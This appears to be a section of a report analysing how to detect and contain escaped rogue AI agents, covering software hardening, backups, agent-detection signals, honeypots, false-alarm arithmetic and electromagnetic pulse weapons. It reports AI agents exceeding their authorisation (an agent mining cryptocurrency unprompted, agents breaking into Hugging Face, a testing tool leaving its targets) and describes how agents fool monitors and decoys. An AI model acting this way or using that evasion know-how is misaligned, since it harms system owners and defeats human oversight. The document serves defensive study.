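Engineers can sometimes rule out a whole kind of flaw, rather than fixing flaws one at a time and leaving an unknown number behind. Memory errors are the obvious target. A program written in C has to keep track of its own memory. If it writes past the end of the space it has set aside, or keeps using space it has given back, an attacker may be able to take control of the program. Four of the five most common weaknesses on the official US list are memory errors, judging by the types CyberScoop names.

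Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Go prevent most of these errors, either by rejecting code that might contain them before it runs or by stopping the program when one occurs. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 per cent to 24 per cent of the flaws in Android over about six years. It did this mainly by writing new code in safer languages rather than replacing the old code, because code that people have used and repaired for years contains fewer flaws per line. DARPA has a programme to translate C into Rust automatically, which would help with code that nobody wants to rewrite by hand.

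Memory-safe software can still be broken into, though. Anthropic's published list of flaws includes many memory errors in programs such as the office suite LibreOffice, but also a way to log in as an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat without a password. Another flaw, in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website belongs to, say, a bank. It was caused by a faulty check, which a programmer could get wrong in any language.

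Formal verification goes further. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the program does only that, and a computer checks every step. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA published such a proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system. The core had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 200,000 lines. The proof shows that the code can't do anything the specification forbids, which rules out buffer overflows and many other errors.

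For their proof, Klein and colleagues explicitly assumed that the processor worked as documented, that the software translating C into machine instructions made no mistakes, and that some hand-written code was correct. Later work removed the need to trust the translation, but some assumptions always remain, including that the specification describes the right behavior.

The main obstacle to proving software correct used to be labour, since the proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel took years of expert work and an ordinary operating system is thousands of times larger. AI systems can now write very long machine-checked proofs, so that obstacle is shrinking. It may be harder to specify what the software should do. We can define exactly what it means to sort a list or encrypt a message, but there is no comparable definition of what a web browser should do with every page on the internet.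 An email program that works perfectly will also still deliver fraudulent messages.

Yudkowsky brings up Rowhammer to challenge the assumption about hardware. Reading the same part of a memory chip over and over can change the data stored next to it, so a program may go wrong even if its proof is flawless. One commenter replied that the attack works only if the attacker knows the exact equipment and can run code on it undisturbed, and that it fails against a system in which three separate computers compare their results and vote. The commenter thought engineers could already build effectively unhackable machines without help from superhuman AI, as long as the machines have fixed code, accept very few inputs and never run code from outside.

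That is a good answer for a satellite controller, but not for the "way more secure" internet, because cloud companies exist to run other people's code and a home computer that couldn't install a program would be of little use. Another commenter in the same exchange pointed out that the network's own monitors would be vulnerable. Software that recognises rogue agents would have to take in a lot of untrusted data and receive constant updates, which would give an attacker many ways in.

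Engineers can also remove some kinds of attack from the network. Internet providers tell one another which addresses they can reach, and for decades they mostly accepted these claims without checking them. Signed records now let a provider reject a false claim to somebody else's addresses. The records make it harder to divert traffic and spy on it, and they would help responders send out patches in a crisis. But they barely affect *b*, because an agent on a hijacked computer uses the same genuine routes as the computer's owner.

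### Keeping going after a break-in

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of RAND doubts that prevention will ever be enough. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that when a system is complicated and its parts depend closely on one another, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody could foresee, whatever safety devices its designers add. Perrow called these failures "normal accidents". Jackson expects AI agents to make them routine, because people are connecting fast and unpredictable software to already fragile systems. He concludes that countries and companies should prepare to withstand the damage and recover.

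The simplest preparation is to keep a backup offline, where attackers can't reach it. When the NotPetya worm struck the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it destroyed all but one copy of the directory that controlled who could log in to what. The surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut happened to have knocked the office off the network. Maersk used it to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

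If a backup was made after a rogue agent got in, restoring it brings the agent back. A restored computer also has the same flaws as before, so the agent can return unless somebody patches them. In the spread model, backups raise *c*, the share of infected machines that defenders clear each day, but don't change *h*.

Resilience also lets defenders act sooner. A hospital that can work on paper for two days, or a water company whose staff can turn the valves by hand, can disconnect its computers as soon as they look suspicious. If disconnecting them would kill patients, staff will wait until they are certain, while the agent spreads. The institutions that most need this ability are often the least able to pay for it, which is why Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, wants government to give small utilities, schools and local authorities tested defensive tools and instructions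 for using them.

Jackson argues for these measures on commercial and national grounds. If two countries get the same benefits from AI, the one that loses less to accidents will come out ahead, and might even overtake a rival that developed advanced AI first. His colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, so that nobody feels driven to win an all-out race. These national incentives matter for Critch's hope of a process involving many actors, because a worldwide network of emitters needs difficult agreements, whereas a country can harden its own hospitals out of self-interest. Its neighbours also benefit, because an agent then has fewer machines from which to attack them.

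### Can defence win?

Defenders' most important advantage is that they can search for flaws before attackers do. The partners that Anthropic (2026) announced in April include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs most of the world's phones, computers and servers. They own or maintain the code, so they can search all of it and change it. A single repair protects every customer who installs it and forces attackers who relied on the flaw to find another. Defenders also have far more computing power than an escaped agent would. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, a large enough search should eventually find them all, and Mozilla's 271 repairs in one version suggest that searches on this scale are now affordable.

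Anthropic expects defenders to gain in the long run but warns of a dangerous period before then, when AI finds flaws faster than people fix them. It says serious open-source flaws take two weeks to patch on average. Adding Verizon's median of 43 days to install a patch gives about two months, not counting the wait for human review. Defenders' head start has to last at least that long to help much, and Anthropic expects many companies to have equally capable models soon. In August, Anthropic made a newer model available to more defenders and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

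Attackers are traditionally thought to have the advantage because a defender has to protect everything and an attacker needs only one way in. If a company has 1,000 computers and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all of them survive is only about 37 per cent.

This argument is decisive for some purposes but not for containment. A developer guarding its model weights has to keep attackers out entirely, because one theft is enough, whereas stopping an agent from spreading only requires keeping the ratio below one. In the worked example, that meant protecting about 71 per cent of machines, which is difficult but far short of perfect protection.

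A more serious problem is that attackers often don't need a software flaw. An agent can rent its computers, and many human hackers get in by other means. Attackers exploited software flaws in 31 per cent of the breaches for which Verizon knew the way in, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, so perfect software would not have prevented the other 69 per cent. Stolen or misused login details accounted for 13 per cent, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Suppliers and other outside companies played some part in 48 per cent of breaches, up from 30 per cent, so a careful organisation can still suffer from another's carelessness. Verizon (2026) notes that its data are from 2025, before the latest AI models, which may since have raised the share of breaches that begin with a software flaw.

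The most familiar remedy for stolen passwords is to require a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical key. Anthropic recommends this, along with safer default settings and thorough logs, because none of them depends on a particular patch arriving in time. Deception is harder to deal with. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to set up a transfer of $1.5 million. The fraud did not require any software to fail. Mythos Preview helped the bank notice and stop the payment, so AI can help defend against deception too.

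Researchers at RAND proposed in 2025 that ordinary safeguards might hold even against a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person. These safeguards include encryption, keeping vital computers off the network, and requiring several people to approve a sensitive action. If an AI had a 10 per cent chance of persuading any one guard, and the guards decided independently, its chance of persuading three in a row would be one in a thousand. That is a best case, because guards who work in the same office and believe the same forged message from their boss aren't independent. Disconnection isn't reliable either, since the Stuxnet worm reached centrifuges in an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. These measures are still valuable because they would make an agent's work slower and riskier.

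## Recognising a rogue agent, and the cost of false alarms

Critch's emitters would act on equipment "appearing" to run rogue agents, but that criterion is too vague for a monitor to apply. Whether an agent is rogue depends on what its developer and user intended, which no sensor can measure. A computer running a rogue agent could send the same commands as one running a tool working as intended.

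A monitor can only collect signs of a rogue agent and raise an alarm when there is enough evidence. Identifying one means establishing whether something on the computer is misbehaving, whether it is an AI agent, and whether anyone responsible for the agent wanted it to behave that way. Security companies detect misbehaviour every day and are getting better at telling whether an AI agent is behind it. Finding out whether anyone wanted the behaviour usually takes a human investigation and sometimes luck.

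### Signs a monitor could use

Network traffic is the easiest sign to collect, because internet providers and websites see it without access to the computer. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, describes an earlier system that picks out agents by the timing and volume of their traffic, even when encryption hides the contents.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tried something similar on their own website. Seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts while the site recorded every keystroke and scroll. The students held keys down longer and typed much less evenly. The agents pasted whole sentences or typed with only a few thousandths of a second between letters. A program trained on these habits distinguished agents from people almost perfectly and caught all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot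 detection caught one.

But most agents on the web act on somebody's behalf, so an alarm for every agent would mostly flag customers' software. By Cloudflare's count, AI bots accounted for 8.7 per cent of web page traffic in 2025. The habits that distinguish agents from people may not last either. Anthropic's browsing agent normally fills in a form all at once, but it typed letter by letter when the researchers asked it to.

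Speed is a strong sign that no person is typing the commands. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an intruder that sent 56 commands to Amazon's cloud in 141 milliseconds. An ordinary script can be just as fast, though, so speed doesn't show that an intruder is an AI.

Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes an intruder that entered a decoy computer Amazon's analysts had built to record such activity. The computer offered tools that the intruder could not have seen before. The intruder used one correctly 348 milliseconds after reading its description, then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a typing error. Its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed its approach. The analysts reasoned that a person would have needed hours to learn the tools and that a fixed script could not have used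 them at all. Even with a complete recording, they had only "moderate confidence" that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

Login records are less useful than they seem because a thief can log in with valid credentials. In one case, an agent found a customer's still-valid access token in the deleted history of a company's code and used it to take control of the customer's workspace.

Power and chip use depend on where the model runs. A computer that runs only the agent's harness uses little power. An agent that runs its own model keeps a graphics chip busy, but so do video games, cryptocurrency mining and the many people who run open models legally.

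A missing identity would be a clearer sign of a rogue agent if all legitimate agents carried one. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key so a website can check who runs it. Wang and colleagues point out that the scheme is voluntary and that even honest operators don't use it consistently. Without a signature, an agent can give a false name. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise found 824 internet addresses being used to search websites for passwords under the names of AI companies' crawlers. None of the addresses belonged to those companies. Requiring signatures would have exposed the impostors, but an agent with a stolen signing key would still pass.

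### Cases that look alike

In late October 2026 someone used an AI agent to attack Perplexity, an AI search company, and try to steal cloud credentials that would give access to powerful AI models. An escaped agent might want the same credentials. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026), the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes at its peak, and in one campaign a single worker agent gave itself 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours. Perplexity learned how the operation worked because the attacker had left more than 10,000 files publicly accessible on a server. A person had chosen the goal, so the agent was a criminal's tool rather than a rogue. Without those files, Perplexity might never have been able to tell the difference from its own logs.

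The traffic reached Perplexity through about 290 proxy addresses, which hid where the requests started. An emitter network that used those addresses to choose targets would have attacked the proxies and left the agent's own server running.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether anyone intended what an agent did. TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns* describes what the security company Sysdig called the first ransomware attack that an AI carried out from start to finish. As part of its evidence, Sysdig noted that the agent went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. The agent encrypted a company's database and demanded payment, but it never saved the key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. The payment address often appears as an example in bitcoin documentation, and Sysdig couldn't say whether the agent had made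 it up or the operator had supplied it. If the agent made it up, the attack wrecked the database without earning the operator any money, which the operator presumably didn't intend.

Security testers break into systems with the owner's permission, and they increasingly use AI to do it. One of their tools, ARTEX, is also popular with criminals, and the FBI warned about it in November. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* (2026) describes 36 runs in which the security company NebuSec let ARTEX attack decoys. In six of them, the tool went beyond its assigned targets, for example by trying to log in to its own database or contacting real outside websites. The same program could therefore be used by a tester or a criminal, and could act much like a rogue agent for a few minutes during an authorised job.

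An AI agent spying for a state might look the same as a rogue agent, but the government behind it could treat the destruction of its computers as an attack. *Can AI Attack the Cloud?* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work on behalf of a state.

The opposite case is an approved agent that starts behaving oddly. In March 2026 a research agent at the Chinese company Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency without instruction, according to the security vendor PacketViper. A human investigator spotted strange entries in the firewall logs days later. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July.

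A computer that is attacking its neighbours should come off the network, whether a criminal, a spy or nobody at all is directing it. The attack is a much weaker reason to destroy the computer, because its owner may be a victim, a tester with a contract or a foreign government.

### Decoys

Decoys, or honeypots, avoid part of the problem. A fake password file has no honest use, so anyone who takes it is at least trespassing. AI agents take decoys very often. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that the security company Tracebit tested agents built on five leading models in an imitation company cloud account, and the decoys raised an alert in every case.

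In a sponsored interview, Big Technology's *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, the head of the security company Horizon3 said that AI attackers took its decoys 92 per cent of the time and expert human testers 37 per cent. The agents often remarked that the bait looked like a trap and took it anyway. The company has a commercial interest in these figures, but even if they are accurate, decoys are good at detecting intruders and poor at showing whether they are AIs or people. The AIs took the bait only about two and a half times as often as the human testers, so an investigator who initially thought a person and an AI equally likely should put the chance of an AI at about 71 per cent after an intruder takes it.

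Some decoys are designed to tell AI agents apart from people and simpler programs. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, which has logged more than 16 million interactions, poses as a vulnerable server and hides instructions that a language model would follow but a simple program would not. Response time helps to rule out people, since agents usually reply within a second and a half.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, went further and built decoys to identify a visitor's model and harness. One poses as a server that holds access keys for electricity substations. Before releasing anything, it requires the visitor to name its model and write short notes justifying the request. Models tend to differ in their wording, so the researchers can compare the notes with samples from known models. Another decoy tests for harnesses that hide part of a password before the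 model sees it. An agent that tries to log in with the shortened password reveals which harness it is using.

On two of the decoys, name and writing style together identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 per cent of runs. The harness test picked the right one of four in 92 per cent of runs. The researchers then told six models to give a false name, and they did so in 92 per cent of runs. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95 per cent to 8 per cent, but style alone was still right 77 per cent of the time. In the main experiment, with all 15 models, style alone was right only about half the time.

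Identifying the model behind an agent helps most when a single company runs it, because the company can search its records for the account responsible. If the model is open, nobody has a complete record. Whether the agent's user wanted the attack can't be determined from the model or the harness.

One decoy did reveal an agent's complete instructions. It posed as an unprotected AI service, and an attacker's agent sent it the instructions while trying to use it as a free AI model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that they allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including stealing passwords, mining cryptocurrency and reinfecting machines that their owners had cleaned. Somebody had plainly written the instructions, so the agent was not rogue, however independent it looked from outside.

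A decoy catches only agents that interact with it, so it may miss one that stays on a hijacked TV box and answers requests from other copies. Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI testing tool that recognised open-source decoys 19 per cent of the time without help and 97 per cent once its instructions listed what to look for.

### Why most alarms would be false

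Even a very accurate monitor would raise mostly false alarms if rogue agents were rare. Suppose it watches 100 million machines, and 100 of them run a rogue agent. If it detects 99 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, it raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are true.

In general, if *r* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is true is

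*p* = *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

Raising *d* from 99 to 100 per cent would add one true alarm. The false-alarm rate matters far more, as the table shows for the same 100 million machines.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1,000,000 | 99 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 100 | 99 | 50% |
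| 1 in 10 million | about 10 | 99 | 91% |

These figures are for a single check of every machine. If the monitor checked once an hour, with independent errors and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, it would raise about 2,400 false alarms a day.

Nobody has shown that a detector of AI agents can reach such rates. The classifier in *FP-Agent* made no mistakes when it used all its data, but only 109 of the 546 human sessions in that data were in the test set. When a test shows no errors in *n* tries, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is almost 3 per cent. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million human sessions without a mistake.

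A second test on every alarm should help. If it wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 100 and kept 99 per cent of the true ones, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100 and leave 98 true ones. But that calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A security tester's computer does scan networks, try passwords and run an AI agent, so any test that catches a rogue agent would probably flag that computer too.

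The base rate also rises as an agent spreads, which makes alarms more reliable. The agent in the earlier worked example grows from one machine to about 1,700 if nobody notices it for two weeks. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, about 14 per cent of alarms would then be true. If the agent reached a million machines, 99 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be true. Waiting for reliable alarms therefore means missing the early days, when the agent is easiest to contain.

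### How sure to be before acting

A 1 per cent chance is enough to act on if acting is cheap. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong shutdown and *H* the harm that a right one prevents (these capitals are unrelated to *c* and *h* in the spread model). Acting gains *H* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worthwhile on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

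*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

*H* must be the harm prevented minus the damage the shutdown does, because the owner of a hijacked computer loses it even when the alarm is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that a rogue agent left running on one machine would do $1 million of damage, including damage done by its copies.

| Response | Cost (*C*) | Net harm prevented (*H*) | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
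| Disconnect the machine for an hour | $1,000 | $999,000 | 0.1% |
| Close its accounts and reinstall its software | $20,000 | $980,000 | 2% |
| Destroy the machine and the electronics around it | $600,000 | $400,000 | 60% |

In the first example, where 1 per cent of alarms are correct, the rule supports only disconnection. Disconnecting every flagged machine would cost about $10 million and prevent about $99 million of damage. Destroying them all would prevent the same damage but cost about $6 billion. Destruction requires alarms that are right 60 per cent of the time, so even a monitor that was right half the time would not justify it. If the pulse did more than $1 million of damage around the machine, even certainty would not justify destruction.

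Mild responses also let staff check whether an alarm was real. They can examine a disconnected computer and restore it within the hour if the alarm was false. If the alarm was true, the agent is already cut off from the network, so destroying the computer would prevent very little further harm. The case for an emitter is therefore strongest where nobody can disconnect the machine more gently.

*H* counts only the harm that this particular shutdown prevents, so $1 million can be a reasonable figure even if a rogue agent could end civilisation. If 99 other copies are still running, destroying one of them does little to avert a catastrophe. Setting *H* in the trillions would lower the threshold almost to zero, and the rule would then approve destroying computers on the faintest suspicion. A value that large is reasonable when defenders have good grounds to think that they have found the only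 copy able to spread, and an alarm from a monitor that is usually wrong isn't good enough grounds.

### A dilemma with four horns

Commenters on Critch's June 2022 post raised the same problem without the arithmetic. One compared the emitters to missiles and wondered how often the system would fire at an innocent target. Another argued that any monitor must be one of four kinds. An imprecise monitor that triggers easily would shut down more or less all computers. An imprecise monitor that rarely triggers would miss a rogue agent. A precise monitor that is never updated would require its designers to have got a very hard task right once and for all, without help from newer AI. A precise monitor that is constantly updated could be attacked through the updates.

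This was a reply to another commenter, who had proposed a monitor that would be hard to take over. Many simple computers would act as sensors, each inspecting part of the network's traffic. When one saw something suspicious, a small device attached to it would send an encrypted alert in a fixed format to a central computer on a closed network. An attacker who captured a sensor could change the details of an alert but could send the central computer nothing else. Each sensor would also signal many times a second that it was still working, so a missing signal would reveal a crash. A person would review the recorded traffic before anyone acted.

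The design is sensible and answers much of the worry about takeover, although an attacker could still forge an alarm about somebody else's computer. It does little about honest mistakes, as its proposer admitted. A rogue agent that doesn't look suspicious enough gets past a monitor whether or not the monitor has been corrupted.

The exchange didn't cover the limits of human review. Reviewing the 10,000 false alarms in the first example would take 5,000 hours at half an hour each, or a day's work for 625 people. People also tend to stop looking closely when nearly all the alarms they review are false. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real here, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

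Recent evidence makes the frozen monitor look worse than it did in 2022. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that over 70 per cent of the attack methods used against AI systems in 2026 were new to Amazon's decoy network, and that almost half exploited flaws published that same year. Pasquini and colleagues argue that every deceptive trick loses value once it is public, and they use AI to keep designing new traps. Updates are hard to avoid, so the serious choice is among the other three options.

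The monitor that raises alarms too readily is the least bad of those, provided that it controls only mild responses. If it wrongly disconnects a computer for an hour, that is a nuisance the decision rule can justify. The same monitor would be intolerable if it controlled an emitter. The dilemma is hard mostly because Critch's sentence joins a vague test to a destructive response.

### Working out who did it

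RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times in spring 2025, with participants, including current and former government officials, playing presidential advisers. In the scenario, they first learned that a cyberattack had turned vehicles, drones, and water and power systems against people and killed 26 in Los Angeles, but they did not know who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

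In all four runs, participants' preferred response depended on who had launched the attack, and the responses were incompatible. If China had, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for fighting around Taiwan. If terrorists had, they wanted a coalition that included China. If a rogue agent had, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. Mistaking a rogue agent for a Chinese attack would mean threatening the country whose help they needed most.

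Participants looked for steps that would be right in every case. They settled on hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They were unsure how to attack the agents directly, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

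An exercise like this shows what officials would want to know, but not how well anyone could find it out, because the organisers gave the players the answer after a week. In the worked example with *b* = 0.7, an agent that nobody is fighting multiplies about 41-fold in a week, which is why the steps that can be taken without identifying a culprit matter so much.

In November 2026, the United States had a series of failures that were hard to attribute. Microsoft's email and messaging services failed worldwide on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide, and on 16 November JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble within hours of each other. The New Indian Express' *Who's minding the tolling bells?* also reports failures at Apple, Delta Air Lines and the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) over the following days.

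On the evening of 16 November, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested on Fox News that AI was causing the outages. "I believe that it's the SI," he said, using the Trump administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* that Mullin was relying on a contact in the technology industry whom he would not name. The contact thought that programs that write and repair their own code were overwhelming older systems. In the same interview, Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain that there had been no cyberattack and that the failures were unrelated.

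The organisations gave more ordinary explanations. The FAA described a flood of data that destabilised old equipment and disrupted 17 of its 22 main control centres, though it was still looking for the root cause. Microsoft blamed a software bug from July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, and ruled out AI agents. Chase also blamed a bug, and an FBI official traced its trouble to a software release earlier that day. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid, but he was relying on intuition and offered no evidence of an agent.

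AI did contribute, but indirectly. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bank executives and NSA officials told Congress that rushed updates had triggered the outages. AI models were finding serious flaws, and organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. This also explains why unconnected companies failed in the same week, which had looked like the work of a single attacker. A monitor that treated simultaneous failures as a sign of a rogue agent would have raised a false alarm over the defenders' own repairs.

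Mullin's reasons for ruling out an attack were weak. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody had claimed responsibility and that officials saw no suspicious traffic or "footprints". A rogue agent has no obvious reason to claim responsibility, and OpenAI had missed its own agents' traffic for days in July. The specific faults that engineers found are much better evidence against an attack. Engineers need time and working computers to find such faults. A shutdown network that had fired on the basis of the first theory would have disabled the machines that banks and air traffic controllers were trying to restart.

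## Disabling computers with electromagnetic pulses

The fourth premise is that someone can disable a rogue agent's machines in time. An electromagnetic pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second, it works without a password or the owner's help, and software can't block it. It is less clear whether the pulse would reach the right machine with enough strength to do lasting damage, and what else it would damage.

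### How a pulse harms a computer

The electric field of a pulse pushes on the electrons in any metal it meets, which creates a voltage in a wire. The field is measured in volts per metre, so the voltage in a short wire lying along it is roughly the field strength multiplied by the wire's length. Computer chips work at a few volts, but *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a study of the US power grid, calculates that a field of 50,000 volts per metre produces about 5,000 volts in a wire 10 centimetres long.

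The pulse carries little energy. In the nuclear pulse that Savage and colleagues use as an example, about a tenth of a joule passes through each square metre, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by 10 centimetres. That energy can still destroy a chip if much of it arrives within billionths of a second in a spot a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, because the heat has no time to spread.

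Whether that happens usually depends on the cables. A computer's internal wires are short and enclosed in a metal case, but the cables plugged into it may run for many metres outside and carry the voltage in. Longer cables pick up more voltage, but only up to a point. In one of the study's calculations, making an overhead power line ten times longer raised the average voltage only from about 6,000 to 7,000 volts, because the signal weakens as it travels along the line.

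Engineers distinguish upset from permanent damage. In an upset, the pulse scrambles the computer's signals, and the computer freezes or makes mistakes until somebody restarts it. Permanent damage means that a part burns out. An upset can lead to permanent damage if the pulse opens a path through which the computer's own power supply burns out a component. Computers are therefore more vulnerable when switched on. A malfunctioning controller can also damage other equipment, for example by heating a boiler with no water in it.

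A pulse that only crashes a server may give defenders a few minutes to disconnect it, but it does not remove a rogue agent. The server can restart, often automatically, with the agent's files still on its disk. Even a pulse that burns out the processor may leave the disk readable. A spare copy of the weights on an unplugged drive would be the hardest to destroy, because the drive has no cables to conduct the pulse and no current of its own that could damage it. Pulses might therefore help contain an agent, but they are a poor way to eradicate one.

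Savage and colleagues describe tests in which engineers fed short pulses directly into the sockets of working devices and raised the voltage until something failed or the test equipment reached its limit.

| Where the pulse went in | Result |
|---|---|
| Serial port of an office computer | Permanent damage at about 750 volts |
| One port of an eight-port network switch | All eight ports stopped at 2,000 to 2,500 volts, but worked after a restart |
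| Network socket of an office computer | Stopped at 4,500 to 5,000 volts, but worked after a restart |
| Telephone modem in an office computer | No failure at 8,000 volts |
| Older mechanical relay from a power substation | No failure at 8,000 volts |

These figures are voltages on a wire, not field strengths. The voltages for two sockets on the same computer differed more than tenfold. The study reports little success in calculating which part of a system will fail, and even less in calculating the failure level to within a factor of ten. Age and wear may also change both without anybody noticing. The designers of an emitter network would have to test every common type of server, and still could not guarantee that a given machine would stop.

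### Shielding and surge protection

A closed metal box reflects most of a pulse, so engineers put sensitive equipment in one. Seams, air vents, windows and incoming cables let some of it through. Engineers measure shielding in decibels, and every 20 decibels cuts the field strength tenfold. Vermeer, relying on CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), gives 20 decibels for a building with metal siding and no windows. Brick and concrete provide less, but still a significant amount.

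Surge protectors guard equipment against pulses that arrive through its cables. When the voltage on a line gets too high, the protector becomes a good conductor and sends the current to the ground. Some substation equipment in the tests had protectors on most of its sockets, and no short pulse damaged it at any level the testers could produce. Replacing metal cables with fibre-optic ones works even better, since glass doesn't conduct electricity.

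Large AI data centres already have much of this protection, though mostly for other reasons. They have few windows and a lot of steel, use fibre for most of their longer connections, and protect their power supplies against lightning. The racks still contain many short copper cables, so a strong enough pulse inside the building could do great damage. An ordinary office is much more exposed. Older tests on telephone exchanges found that a nuclear pulse could induce 1,000 to 10,000 volts on cables inside the building, which is enough to stop the network switch in the table and perhaps damage the computers connected to it.

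### Is an emitter a bomb?

In the comments under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an engineer with experience of safety-critical systems doubted that anyone could build a "pulse emitter". The engineer thought non-nuclear pulses were "still based on chemical warheads", and that Critch's network was therefore a network of missiles.

An explosively driven generator is a munition, because it converts some of an explosive's energy into a pulse and destroys itself in the process. Other devices run on electricity and can fire repeatedly. Some of these send out a steady beam at nearly a single frequency, as a very powerful radar does, and others send out short pulses spread over many frequencies. *Fear of Frying* (Radasky, 2014) describes one of the pulsed devices, the US Air Force's experimental Jolt simulator, which produced 50,000 volts per metre at a distance of 100 metres. "Emitter"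 is a fair name for reusable equipment that a government could install permanently on a roof.

But the rest of the objection holds up. A machine built to wreck other people's electronics is a weapon, whether it runs on explosives or mains electricity. The commenter also asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the suspected agent in China or Russia. Fixed emitters would cover only the countries that agreed to install them. Attacking a computer anywhere else would require sending an aircraft or a missile, which is what the commenter feared.

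### Why drones are easier to stop than servers

Armed forces have recently made progress with microwave weapons against drones. In April 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence announced that soldiers had used a radio-wave weapon to bring down two swarms in a single engagement, and more than 100 drones across all the trials. It said the weapon had a range of up to one kilometre and cost about 10 pence a shot. In August 2025 the American company Epirus said that its Leonidas system had defeated all 61 drones sent against it in a demonstration in Indiana, 49 of them at once.

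These results show that emitters can fire repeatedly and hit many targets at a time, but they are much weaker evidence about servers. A small drone flies in the open, often in a plastic shell that provides little shielding, and the wires to its motors are exposed. If its flight controller freezes for a second or two, the drone may hit the ground before it can recover, so a temporary upset can be as effective as permanent damage. A server resumes or restarts after a freeze of that length.

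The closest published test to Critch's idea comes from a missile project called CHAMP. In October 2012, Boeing and the US Air Force flew a missile carrying a microwave weapon over a test range in Utah, where it fired at seven targets in about an hour. One was a two-storey building full of running computers, and Boeing reported that the screens went dark within seconds. The cameras recording the test also failed. This is good evidence that a microwave weapon can stop office computers through a wall. It doesn't show that the computers were beyond repair, and a building on a test range may have much thinner walls than a data centre. The weapon also had to be flown close to the building on a missile.

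Long-range interference is common, but it works differently from burning out a chip. In May 2012, more than 500 aircraft using South Korean airports and hundreds of ships reported problems with satellite navigation. Officials traced the cause to a North Korean city about 50 kilometres from one of the airports. Radasky correctly cites this as an electromagnetic attack, but satellite navigation signals are so faint at ground level that a modest transmitter can drown them out from far away. Burning out a chip takes a far stronger field, and that field fades quickly with distance.

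### Distance and 20 decibels

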